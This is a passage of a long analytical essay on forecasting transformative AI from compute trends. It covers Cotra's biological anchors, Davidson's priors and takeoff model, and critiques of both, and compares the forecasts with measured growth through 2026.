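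Effective compute can meet the short-horizon requirement before growth has to slow, even if algorithms improve only twofold a year, which would still give about 2e32 FLOP in 2030. The genome and medium-horizon requirements are borderline. Threefold annual progress brings effective compute to within about half an order of magnitude of each, but twofold progress falls short of both. At either rate in the table, effective compute does not reach the long-horizon or evolution requirements by 2030.

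Counting only physical compute, developers can expect to pass just one of the medians by 2030, the lifetime anchor's 1e28 FLOP. A 1e31 FLOP run that year would need a system costing roughly $5 trillion, even if the run lasted nine months. Everything else in the table depends on the assumption that savings measured on existing models also apply to networks many orders of magnitude larger.

After 2030 the remaining distance shrinks much more slowly. If algorithms improve threefold a year until then, the long-horizon requirement will still be 3.9 orders of magnitude away. Closing that gap would take about six more years if physical compute then grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. If their progress, measured in orders of magnitude per year, halves, closing the gap would take ten years, and if it stops, it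 would take 27 years. For the evolution anchor, the corresponding times are 11, 18 and 47 years.

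## From orders of magnitude to yearly probabilities

To turn the remaining distance into a probability, a forecaster has to decide how likely each part of it is to contain the compute requirement. The simplest choice is to treat every order of magnitude as equally likely. Suppose transformative AI needs somewhere between Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP and the evolution anchor's 1e41, a range of 14.3 orders of magnitude. Training compute that grows fivefold a year crosses 0.70 of an order annually, so

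chance in the next year = 0.70 ÷ 14.3 ≈ 4.9%

At the pace of growth before 2010, 0.17 orders a year, the same belief about the requirement gives 1.2%.

Threefold yearly gains from better algorithms since 2020 have already shortened the distance to 11.9 orders of magnitude, and they speed up the growth of effective compute to 1.18 orders a year. Together, these effects raise the chance of transformative AI in the next year to 9.9%, or to 14% if the gains are sixfold. If it doesn't arrive that year, the chance for the following year rises to 11% in the threefold case.

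This assumes that 1e41 FLOP would certainly be enough. Cotra thought the probability was at most about 85%. Setting aside 15% for larger requirements lowers the 9.9% to 8.4%.

### When growth slows

If the largest training run reaches 2e29 FLOP in 2030 and then grows only 1.4-fold a year, the yearly chance falls by an amount that depends on algorithmic progress.

| | Chance of reaching the requirement by 2030 | Yearly chance just after 2030, if it has not happened |
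|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 18% | 1.2% |
| Threefold algorithmic gains that stop in 2030 | 42% | 2.1% |
| Threefold gains, then half as fast | 42% | 5.6% |
| Threefold gains throughout | 42% | 9.0% |

If only compute contributed to progress, the yearly chance would drop to a quarter of its present level. If algorithms also kept improving at full speed, it would barely drop, because five years of failure would have ruled out over 40% of the range. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, so the two middle rows are more realistic than the last.

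The 42% is striking given how little information the calculation uses. It doesn't account for what existing systems can do, and it assumes that developers lack only compute.

### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman made the case for this way of thinking in 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He notes that training compute grew faster after 2010, so researchers were trying out possible compute requirements for AI about four times as fast as they had for most of the field's history. In his view, this makes the present "a period with a very elevated chance of AI per year".

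He also needs lower and upper bounds for the range. At the lower end, he doubts that anyone could have built AGI with the compute that a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute, which is roughly what early researchers had. He admits that comparisons with biology can mislead. A calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of a brain's compute, because arithmetic suits machines that take fast, reliable steps one after another. For the upper bound, he uses the compute needed to repeat evolution by brute force, minus the savings a designer could easily make.

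Shulman says that in the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly over this range, with some on 1e25, 1e30 and 1e35 operations. He would have lowered the probability for the next five or ten years, because in 2005 nothing looked close to AGI. By 2023 he expected the current growth in compute to cover about half of the remaining range within a decade or so. Someone who starts from an even spread and thinks people will eventually build AGI should put about half of their probability on that period. He thought the rapid progress of language models supported this.

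Shulman's "half" depends on counting gains from algorithms. GPT-4, the largest model when he spoke, had used about 2e25 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would cover only a quarter of the orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 1e41 FLOP. Adding threefold yearly gains from algorithms raises that to just over half.

His adjustment for 2005 matters as much as the even spread. If a forecaster may take probability away from years when AI looks weak, they should also add some when it looks strong. How much to add is a judgment about AI systems that counting FLOP doesn't help with.

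### Learning from failure

An even spread needs an upper limit, and few people are confident about where to put it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to do without one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. His definition of AGI also requires that it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

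He began with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Laplace devised to work out the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the start, then after n failures

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%.

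Davidson rejected this answer because the rule begins with a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have believed that in 1956. The rule also gives a different answer if a trial is a month instead of a year, in which case the 91% becomes 99%. He replaced it with a more general version:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, and v controls how quickly failures lower the chance (a smaller v means a faster fall). Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson kept v at 1 for most of his calculations but raised N to 300, and he considered anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. He chose these values by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that a scientific field has set out to build, and with inventions that transformed how people work. He calls the result a "semi-informative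 prior", a starting probability based on a little general knowledge but no details.

With N at 300, the 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Someone who already expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. So in this framework, a very low forecast has to come from pessimism about AI before the research started rather than from the failures since.

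A yearly chance of 0.27% is far below the 5% or 10% from the even spread. One reason is that a calendar year counts as one trial, whether researchers doubled their effort that year or did nothing. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial.

One definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He set the starting chance so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would give the same answer as before. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. At that rate, each year contains roughly two and a half times as many trials, which raises the probability of AGI by 2036 to 8%.

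The other was a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. The starting chance is harder to set here, and Davidson used several methods:

- He compared compute with research. By his estimate, the total amount of AI research doubled during the seven years in which OpenAI found a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image classifiers. He concluded that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of compute.
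- He assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time training runs reached the lifetime anchor, 1e24 FLOP.
- He assumed a 50% chance by the evolution anchor, 1e41 FLOP, and started counting trials only at 1e21 FLOP. That is enough to run a brain-sized program for about two weeks, which he thought developers would need just to find its bugs.
- He spread 80% of the probability evenly between 1e21 and 1e41 FLOP and left 20% for anything higher.

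| Method | AGI by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | AGI by 2036 if it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research | 7% | 13% |
| 50% chance by the lifetime anchor | 9% | 16% |
| 50% chance by the evolution anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread | 15% | 29% |

Davidson's average for compute was 15%. He assumed that compute would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, so the two columns correspond to growth of 3.3 and 6.3 orders of magnitude from GPT-3. Grok 4 was already 3.2 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 in 2025.

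The bottom two rows cover the same range of compute. Under the update rule, each order of magnitude that fails to produce AGI is a sign that AGI is harder than it seemed, so the chance of success at the next one falls. Under the even spread that chance rises, because each failure leaves fewer values the compute requirement could take. For a year of fivefold growth starting from Grok 4, the update rule gives a 2.7% chance of AGI and Davidson's even spread gives 3.6%. If training runs reached 1e36 FLOP without producing AGI, the rule would give 2% a year and the even spread 7%.

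Which of them to use depends on how far one trusts 1e41 FLOP as the top of the range. Davidson recommends the even spread to anyone who thinks AGI is very likely by that point. The case for treating 1e41 as a soft ceiling is fairly good, and the choice makes little difference at the present level of compute.

Davidson's overall estimate weighted the three kinds of trial equally and gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible. This produced an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100. He acknowledged that the framework assumes every trial has the same chance of success, though he found that models in which researchers must complete several steps in order give similar results after a few decades. He also acknowledged that it leaves out how close existing systems are to AGI, which he thought made its near-term probabilities too high. That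 criticism was fair in 2021, but for the systems of 2026, the same omission could just as well make the probabilities too low.

### How Cotra got to 2052

Cotra had a full probability distribution for the compute requirement, so she didn't need an even spread or a count of failures. To attach dates to it, she forecast the price of compute, the most anyone would spend on a training run, and the gains from better algorithms. Together, these forecasts give the largest affordable run in each year, measured by the compute it would need with 2020 algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her distribution at or below that year's amount.

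Davidson quotes tentative projections from a draft of Cotra's report in which compute becomes a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036 and spending on the largest run could reach $100 billion. GPT-3's training took 3e23 FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. Spending about 22,000 times as much, at a hundredth of the price per FLOP, would buy between 6e29 and 7e29 FLOP. If algorithms had also improved tenfold, the run's effective compute would be just below the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP. That would cover most of the 5% probability Cotra gave to the lifetime hypothesis, nearly half of the 20% she gave to short horizons, and the lower tails of the other hypotheses.

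According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These figures imply that if transformative AI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is about 1% until 2031, just under 3% from then until 2052, and just under 2% for the rest of the century. The yearly chance is highest between 2031 and 2052 because that is when effective compute passes through the requirements the report weights most heavily.

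Much of the wait until 2052 comes from Cotra's growth forecasts. Her median requirement of roughly 3e34 FLOP is eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Covering that distance in 32 years requires an average of 0.34 orders of magnitude a year, including gains from cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Physical compute alone has grown twice as fast since 2020. Someone could accept everything Cotra said about brains and still reach a much earlier date by assuming faster growth.

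### When AI speeds up its own development

All these calculations assume that people do the research without help from AI. Davidson's second report on the subject, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), keeps Cotra's approach but lets AI contribute to its own progress. Astral Codex Ten explains that impressive systems attract investors, who pay for larger training runs, and that AI systems also take over part of the work of improving algorithms and chips.

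Davidson's report estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Its median estimate is that AI able to do all jobs would require about 1e35 FLOP of effective compute. How much less compute AI would need to do 20% of jobs is mostly guesswork. The AI of early 2023 seemed well short of 20%, which rules out a gap of more than about nine orders of magnitude. Brain size differs by less than one order of magnitude between more and less capable people, which suggests a small gap. Davidson chose a range of one to nine orders of magnitude, with about four the most likely.

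One of his examples shows how strong the effect on research could be. Suppose 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so that a doubling takes 40,000 years of work. By the time AGI exists, the easy ideas will have been found, and a doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. If training the AGI took 1e32 FLOP over four months, the hardware must perform about 1e25 FLOP/s. A tenth of that hardware could run 100 million copies of the AGI at 1e16 FLOP/s each. If each copy does the work of one researcher, they finish 4 million years of work in about two weeks.

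In practice the copies would often have to wait for a training run to finish, a factory to make new chips, or a person to do something that AI still can't. Davidson represented these delays with a formula that economists use to describe machines replacing workers. In its simplest form, AI does a share s of the research tasks at unlimited speed and people do the remaining tasks at their old pace. Then

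greatest possible speed-up = (1 − s)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. More negative values mean worse bottlenecks. Davidson used −0.5, based on comparable cases in economics. At that value, automating 20% of the tasks speeds up research by a factor of at most 1.6, automating half by at most 4, and automating 90% by at most 100. So AI could do a lot of the work for years without much visible effect and then accelerate research very quickly.

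Davidson's full model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. He ran many simulations, drawing each parameter's value from a range he chose. In the typical result, effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year until around 2040, when AI can do much of the research on algorithms and chips. AI can do every job by 2043, about three years after it can do 20% of them, and within another year it is far better than people at nearly everything.

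The model's dates depend on the assumed compute requirement, so 2043 is no more secure than Cotra's estimate of what a brain-sized network needs. Changing most inputs only shifts the acceleration earlier or later, though a set of conservative values for all of them does remove it. Astral Codex Ten also suggests that forecasts like these tend to match what people already believe, because a modeller who gets a strange answer reconsiders the inputs. Davidson's date is later than Cotra's, even though he added something that speeds AI up, because his report had helped convince her to move her median earlier, to 2040.

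The yearly probabilities depend largely on whether AI can automate much of AI research before budgets stop growing. If it can, the slowdown after 2030 may be brief or may not happen, and the yearly chance would rise in years when the simple model has it falling. If the necessary compute is more than developers can buy by then, feedback from AI speeding up AI research has little effect until much later.

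### Knowing the rate without knowing the level

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this kind of forecast is a mistake. His dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, set in 1988. Moravec had estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 1e13 operations a second. He predicted human-level AI for about 2010, by which time he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but no human-level AI appeared.

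Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would require at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first of these. To show why that isn't enough, Yudkowsky offers a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

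This is a good argument against naming a year, as Moravec did, but a weaker one against giving a probability. Suppose the minimum IQ were somewhere from 0 to 100 points above the cleverest person alive, with every value equally likely. The minimum falls by two thirds of a point a year, so the chance of disaster would be about 0.7% a year, or 2.7% if the law sped up fourfold. The even spread over orders of magnitude works the same way. It can't predict when AGI will arrive, but it can show that one decade is more dangerous or promising than another.

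Yudkowsky also argues that the brain is a poor guide to how much compute AGI needs. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can take a billion steps one after another, which for some tasks requires far fewer operations in total. He also says the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of physics require for its computation. This proves little, because it concerns the energy used per operation, not the number of operations a mind needs. His point about speed is stronger. If he is right, though, AGI is probably closer than Cotra thought, as Yudkowsky himself believes. Astral Codex Ten mentions that he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

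His claim that the method always fails is based on few past forecasts. Some of the other early forecasts gave dates as late as 2030, and Moravec's left out the compute needed for training.

### How much depends on Moore's law

Nostalgebraist's complaint that Cotra's long report comes down to a belief in Moore's law applies more to some dates than to others. Over the next year, budgets and algorithms matter much more than cheaper chips, which supply 0.17 of the 1.18 orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows each year. If chips stopped improving tomorrow and everything else carried on, the chance for the next year would fall from 9.9% to 8.5%.

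By the 2040s, budgets can no longer grow as fast, so a forecast centred on 2052 depends on decades of improvement in chips that nobody can guarantee. Astral Codex Ten argues that a forecast may reasonably depend on a single uncertain number, but that a model with dozens of inputs can make readers overlook it. That seems right, and it is a reason to trust the method more for the next five years than for the middle of the century.

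Marius Hobbhahn objected that some of the most important inputs to Cotra's model were fixed numbers when they should have been ranges. This can greatly change the probability of early dates. If a requirement is eight orders of magnitude away and growth is fixed at 0.4 orders a year, reaching it takes 20 years, and the chance of getting there within ten is zero. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 orders a year, the chance is one in three, because the fastest rate gets there in ten years. A wide range for the requirement partly masks this problem, since it always puts some probability on requirements that are close, but uncertainty about growth still adds to the chance of a very early or very late arrival.

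### Is an even spread arbitrary?

The ends of the range are open to dispute. If the ceiling were 1e36 FLOP instead of 1e41, the yearly chance from compute alone would be 7.5% instead of 4.9%, and with a ceiling of 1e47 it would be 3.4%. Davidson makes the same criticism of even spreads in general, and adds that the probability drops abruptly to zero at the top for no good reason. Still, moving the ceiling by eleven orders of magnitude changes the yearly chance by a factor of only 2.2, less than the factor of four from returning to the pre-2010 pace of growth.

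Spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude is easier to defend than giving every FLOP an equal chance, because the forecast is the same whether it is based on training compute or model size. Under Chinchilla's rule, training compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds two orders of magnitude of compute. An even spread over orders of magnitude of parameters is therefore also even over orders of magnitude of compute, and the yearly probabilities are the same. Giving every parameter an equal chance would lead to a different forecast from giving every FLOP an equal chance.

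Cotra's weights give a similar result, which is also reassuring. She put about half of her probability below 3e34 FLOP and only a few percent below 1e28. That leaves an average of roughly 7% for each of the six and a half orders of magnitude in between, compared with 8.4% under the even spread. This range includes the level of effective compute that developers have reached. Cotra considered learning theory, animal brains and the difficulty of training on long tasks, yet for the next few years her weights lead to nearly the same yearly chance as the even spread, which assumes no knowledge at all. The two would differ more at higher levels of compute, where she thought some requirements much more plausible than others.

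The main weakness of spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude is that it ignores evidence people have. The probability a forecaster gives the next order of magnitude should depend on whether they have watched AI systems fail at simple jobs or succeed at hard ones.

### Bounds instead of dates

Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticism but still thinks the method is useful. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI in one giant training run of the kind Cotra describes. He expects narrower systems to be profitable, attract money and data, and gradually take over more of the economy, until some combination of them can automate most of science. He also agrees that compute is probably not the only obstacle. Climate modelers try to include every major influence on temperature, but Cotra's model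 leaves out several factors that will almost certainly matter to AI timelines, so he doesn't treat 2052 as a best guess.

Karnofsky uses Cotra's report to judge which forecasts would be hard to defend. In Cotra's projections, developers can afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing by 2060, and they will have had forty years to deal with other obstacles. By 2100, they can afford as much computation as all animals in history performed. From these projections, Karnofsky derives a probability for each date and a range outside which he finds it hard to understand someone's reasoning.

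| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

These numbers are also matters of judgment. He says that for most subjects, if he would be mildly surprised by something not happening, he would give it a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered his figure for 2060 to 50% because he thinks a claim this large carries a burden of proof.

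The defence works well for the question Karnofsky cared about, whether to take the possibility seriously this century, but it helps much less with the next ten years. His limits for 2036, set fifteen years in advance, are consistent with any yearly chance from 0.7% to 4.5%.

If algorithms improve threefold a year until 2030 and half as fast afterwards, the even spread gives about a 61% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky thought anything above 50% was too high because every story he had heard about transformative AI by then needed several uncertain things to go right. For example, training on long tasks might prove unavoidable, or fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data and practice environments. The even spread leaves out these obstacles, so its figure is too high unless developers have already overcome most of them.

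## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can check a forecast for 2052 yet, but the years since 2020 have tested the growth rates behind it. Cotra expected that by 2025 some developer would spend $1 billion on the compute for a single training run, and that each dollar would buy about 4e17 FLOP:

$1e9 × 4e17 FLOP per dollar = 4e26 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP, roughly three orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's 3e23. Cotra's forecast of that growth was almost exactly right, but she was partly lucky, because two errors cancelled out. The largest runs were probably cheaper than she expected, since Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, but each dollar bought more compute than she expected.

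Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts made in 2022 by superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests. About thirty of them answered each question, in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column of the table gives the measured values.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters, 2022 | Record |
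|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | about $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 4 times until 2025, then about 1.4 times | 1.09 times after 2024 | 2.4 to 3.5 times |
| Yearly growth in compute per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.49 times since 2023 |
| Yearly growth in the length of runs | left out | not asked | 1.4 times since 2020 |
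| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 1.5 times, for image classifiers | about 3 times, disputed |

Leaving out the length of training runs had little effect on the accuracy of Cotra's forecast, because she forecast the total cost of a run, which already accounts for its length.

However, her forecast of physical compute is starting to look low. She expected spending to reach $100 billion by 2040. With slowly falling prices, that implies compute growth of 1.8 times a year after 2025. On that path, the largest run of 2026 would use about 7e26 FLOP, roughly half of Nesov's guess for this year's largest models. The largest run of 2030 would use 7e27 FLOP, less than a twentieth of what Epoch AI considers feasible.

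The clearest error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three and a half years, which would have cut it by a factor of three to six between 2020 and 2025. Threefold yearly gains would have cut it by a factor of 240, a difference of 1.6 to 2 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten quotes her explanation for this choice of halving time. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers, and from software for a standard set of optimisation problems, whose running time had halved every 13 months. She lengthened these times because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test, while nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She also said that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

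Cotra had a sensible reason for lengthening them, and the measurements that contradict her are uncertain. If much of the threefold gain comes from transformers replacing older designs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, she was less wrong about progress since 2020 than this comparison suggests.

### How the superforecasters did

Combining the superforecasters' median forecasts for spending and the price of compute gives about 2.5e25 FLOP for the largest training run by the end of 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4, which took about that much compute to train, less than five months after the tournament closed. The top of the superforecasters' 90% range implies 1e26 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3 used more than four times as much in early 2025.

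Hadshar quotes the teams' reasons for their forecasts. Some forecasters thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. One team expected a shortage of text to keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla. Many relied on an outdated Wikipedia article for the price of compute, so they predicted future prices higher than those already available. The forecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithms, but their question covered only image classifiers.

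Replacing Cotra's numbers with the superforecasters' medians in her model moves the typical date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. Most of the difference arises because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly, and the price of compute to fall more slowly, than Cotra did. So far, both have changed faster than the superforecasters predicted.

Their direct answers were even more sceptical. The median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, where the survey defined transformative AI by a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Cotra's model gives about 35% with the superforecasters' own inputs. They must have doubted her compute requirement, or doubted that enough compute would make the economy grow that fast.

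### The gap between forecast and growth

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that Cotra's date was wrong because of her estimate of algorithmic progress. By his account, she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The larger number is the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and a threefold gain from algorithms. Oddly, 3.6 is both the forecast growth of effective compute and the measured growth of physical compute alone.

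Alexander took his comparison from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025. Crox's own figures are 2.5-fold for expected growth and about 12-fold for observed growth. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error with Alexander's numbers, but just over half with Crox's. The rest of the error in Crox's comparison comes from physical compute, which grew only about 1.9-fold a year in Davidson's model.

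Crox replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and estimated the compute requirement from what existing AI could do. Crox supposed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and put their training at about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, with 2022 as the baseline. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% automation to full automation takes about six orders of magnitude more compute. By these estimates, full automation would need about 2e32 FLOP, while Davidson's online model had assumed 1e36.

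| Change to Davidson's model | AI can do every job by |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's final estimate, an average over several scenarios, was about 2030. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. According to Crox, those numbers bring the model's estimate only to late 2034, and the lower requirement on its own moves the estimate more than the faster growth does. So Alexander is wrong that correcting the growth rates was enough. Crox also had to change the requirement, which is the subject of most of the argument over Cotra's method.

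The new requirement depends on the 2.5% figure, which nobody has measured. Crox cites METR's tests, in which late-2024 models matched the scores of researchers who had worked on the same problem for about four hours. But those tests covered only seven or eight chosen problems, so they don't measure a share of all research. Crox's aggressive scenario starts at 10% and requires only 4.5 orders of magnitude, so AI does every task by the end of 2026. The conservative scenario starts at 1%, requires eight orders of magnitude and assumes slower growth, which moves the date to 2036.

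### Whether capability has followed compute

An accurate forecast of compute is useful only if AI systems become more capable as compute grows. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, in September 2026. Progress has been steady enough that forecasters who expected more compute to keep producing better models were right.

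Since April 2024, capability has risen faster relative to training compute, probably because of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since then, up from about 8, while training compute has grown no faster. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout, each tenfold increase came with about 11 points before April 2024 and about 21 after.

Forecasters can count the faster progress as effective compute by attributing it to better algorithms, which makes the link hard to test. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, assumes in its model that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. It notes that effective compute has no meaning without some measure of capability, and that treating training compute as the one number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught". Also, nobody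 knows what score a transformative system would get.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a closer measure of useful work. It rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Over the years up to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every four months, again without any matching change in training compute. The latest firm estimate is "at least 16 hours", for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR considers longer estimates unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so its data cannot show whether the trend has continued. The tasks also mostly involve software, and their goals are clearer than those of most jobs.

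Alexander argues that these horizons show Cotra's hypothesis based on seconds is wrong, because models now do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length concerns the feedback a model gets in training. If someone learns arithmetic from thousands of ten-second sums and then uses it on a tax return that takes all afternoon, their horizon is an afternoon by METR's measure but ten seconds by Cotra's.

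Long METR horizons are therefore not evidence against Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, and may even support it. Effective compute going well past 1e31 FLOP without producing transformative AI would count against it. Estimates for 2026 put effective compute within about one order of magnitude of that level, so this test is only beginning.

### One bad input or a bad method

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound but that she got one number badly wrong. He credits her with expecting progress to come from larger training runs and to stay smooth enough to measure. Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and in Alexander's view none has. Alexander thinks reasoning models were a real change but too small to count as such an approach. He does give Yudkowsky credit for a broader argument, that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning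 worked quickly or because people would find something better.

Alexander also defends the strange anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Removing them barely changes the median, which stays near the compute required to train a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects this defence. It compares Cotra to an economist who forecasts ordinary growth but gives a 10% chance each to the Second Coming and to the arrival of generous aliens. The two might cancel out in the average, but a prime minister would stop trusting the rest of the forecast. The reply argues that adding up the nervous activity of worms similarly shows that Cotra's method of estimation was disconnected from the question.

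Its more general point is about multiplying guesses. Suppose an estimate is the product of five numbers, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction. Some errors cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

which is good for an estimate that takes a few minutes. If each number is wrong by a factor of 100, the same rule gives an error of about 30,000, and no amount of care with the arithmetic will help. Several of Cotra's inputs are of this second type. The horizon length alone ranges over nine orders of magnitude.

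This is a strong objection to using 2052 as a best guess, but a weaker one to using the method to find a range, because Cotra's distribution was wide enough to include errors of that size. Her range of dates was too narrow mainly because she used the fixed growth rates that Hobbhahn criticised. With those rates, her model gave only about an 8% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030.

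The two sides also disagree about whether reasoning models were the kind of surprise that Yudkowsky had in mind. According to the reply, they were, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. A commenter answered that reasoning models had delivered perhaps two years of progress almost for free, but that such gains cannot continue for long because each answer eventually costs more than hiring a person. Both could be right. Reasoning changed how much capability a given training run produces, which Cotra's method assumes will change only gradually, but it did not make training compute irrelevant.

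Transformative AI has not arrived, so both essays treat Cotra's 2052 date as refuted by comparing it with other people's current expectations. The reply argues that a forecast should be judged by whether it came true, and concludes that Cotra's was bad and Yudkowsky's much better. Current expectations rest on six more years of evidence and deserve more weight than Cotra's, but they could also be wrong. The record so far shows that she underestimated growth, but not yet how far off her compute requirement was.

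### Cotra's revisions and the forecasts of late 2026

Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Hadshar lists Cotra's corrections to the price of compute. Newer chips did two to three times as much work per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and training runs were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. At the growth rate in her model, an order of magnitude moves the forecast by only about three years, so cheaper compute explains less than half of the ten-year change. Alexander supposes her median is even earlier now.

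The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Both moved their dates later during 2025, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again. The forecast is for when AI becomes an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

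Part of the reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He based that change on his judgment of a product and could not have derived it from measurements of compute.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still include a compute requirement in their model, but they don't base it on the brain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they set it by extrapolating one of three trends: METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, or "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They trust uplift most. In a simplified version of the model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months and the level needed at 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to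 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift reaches 20 in May 2028. This calculation leaves out compute, but in the full model slower growth in data centres delays the result.

The starting uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated in surveys that AI sped up their work fourfold. A METR study measured a gain of 4% to 20%, but METR thought this was too low because keen users of AI were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 delays the forecast date by a year.

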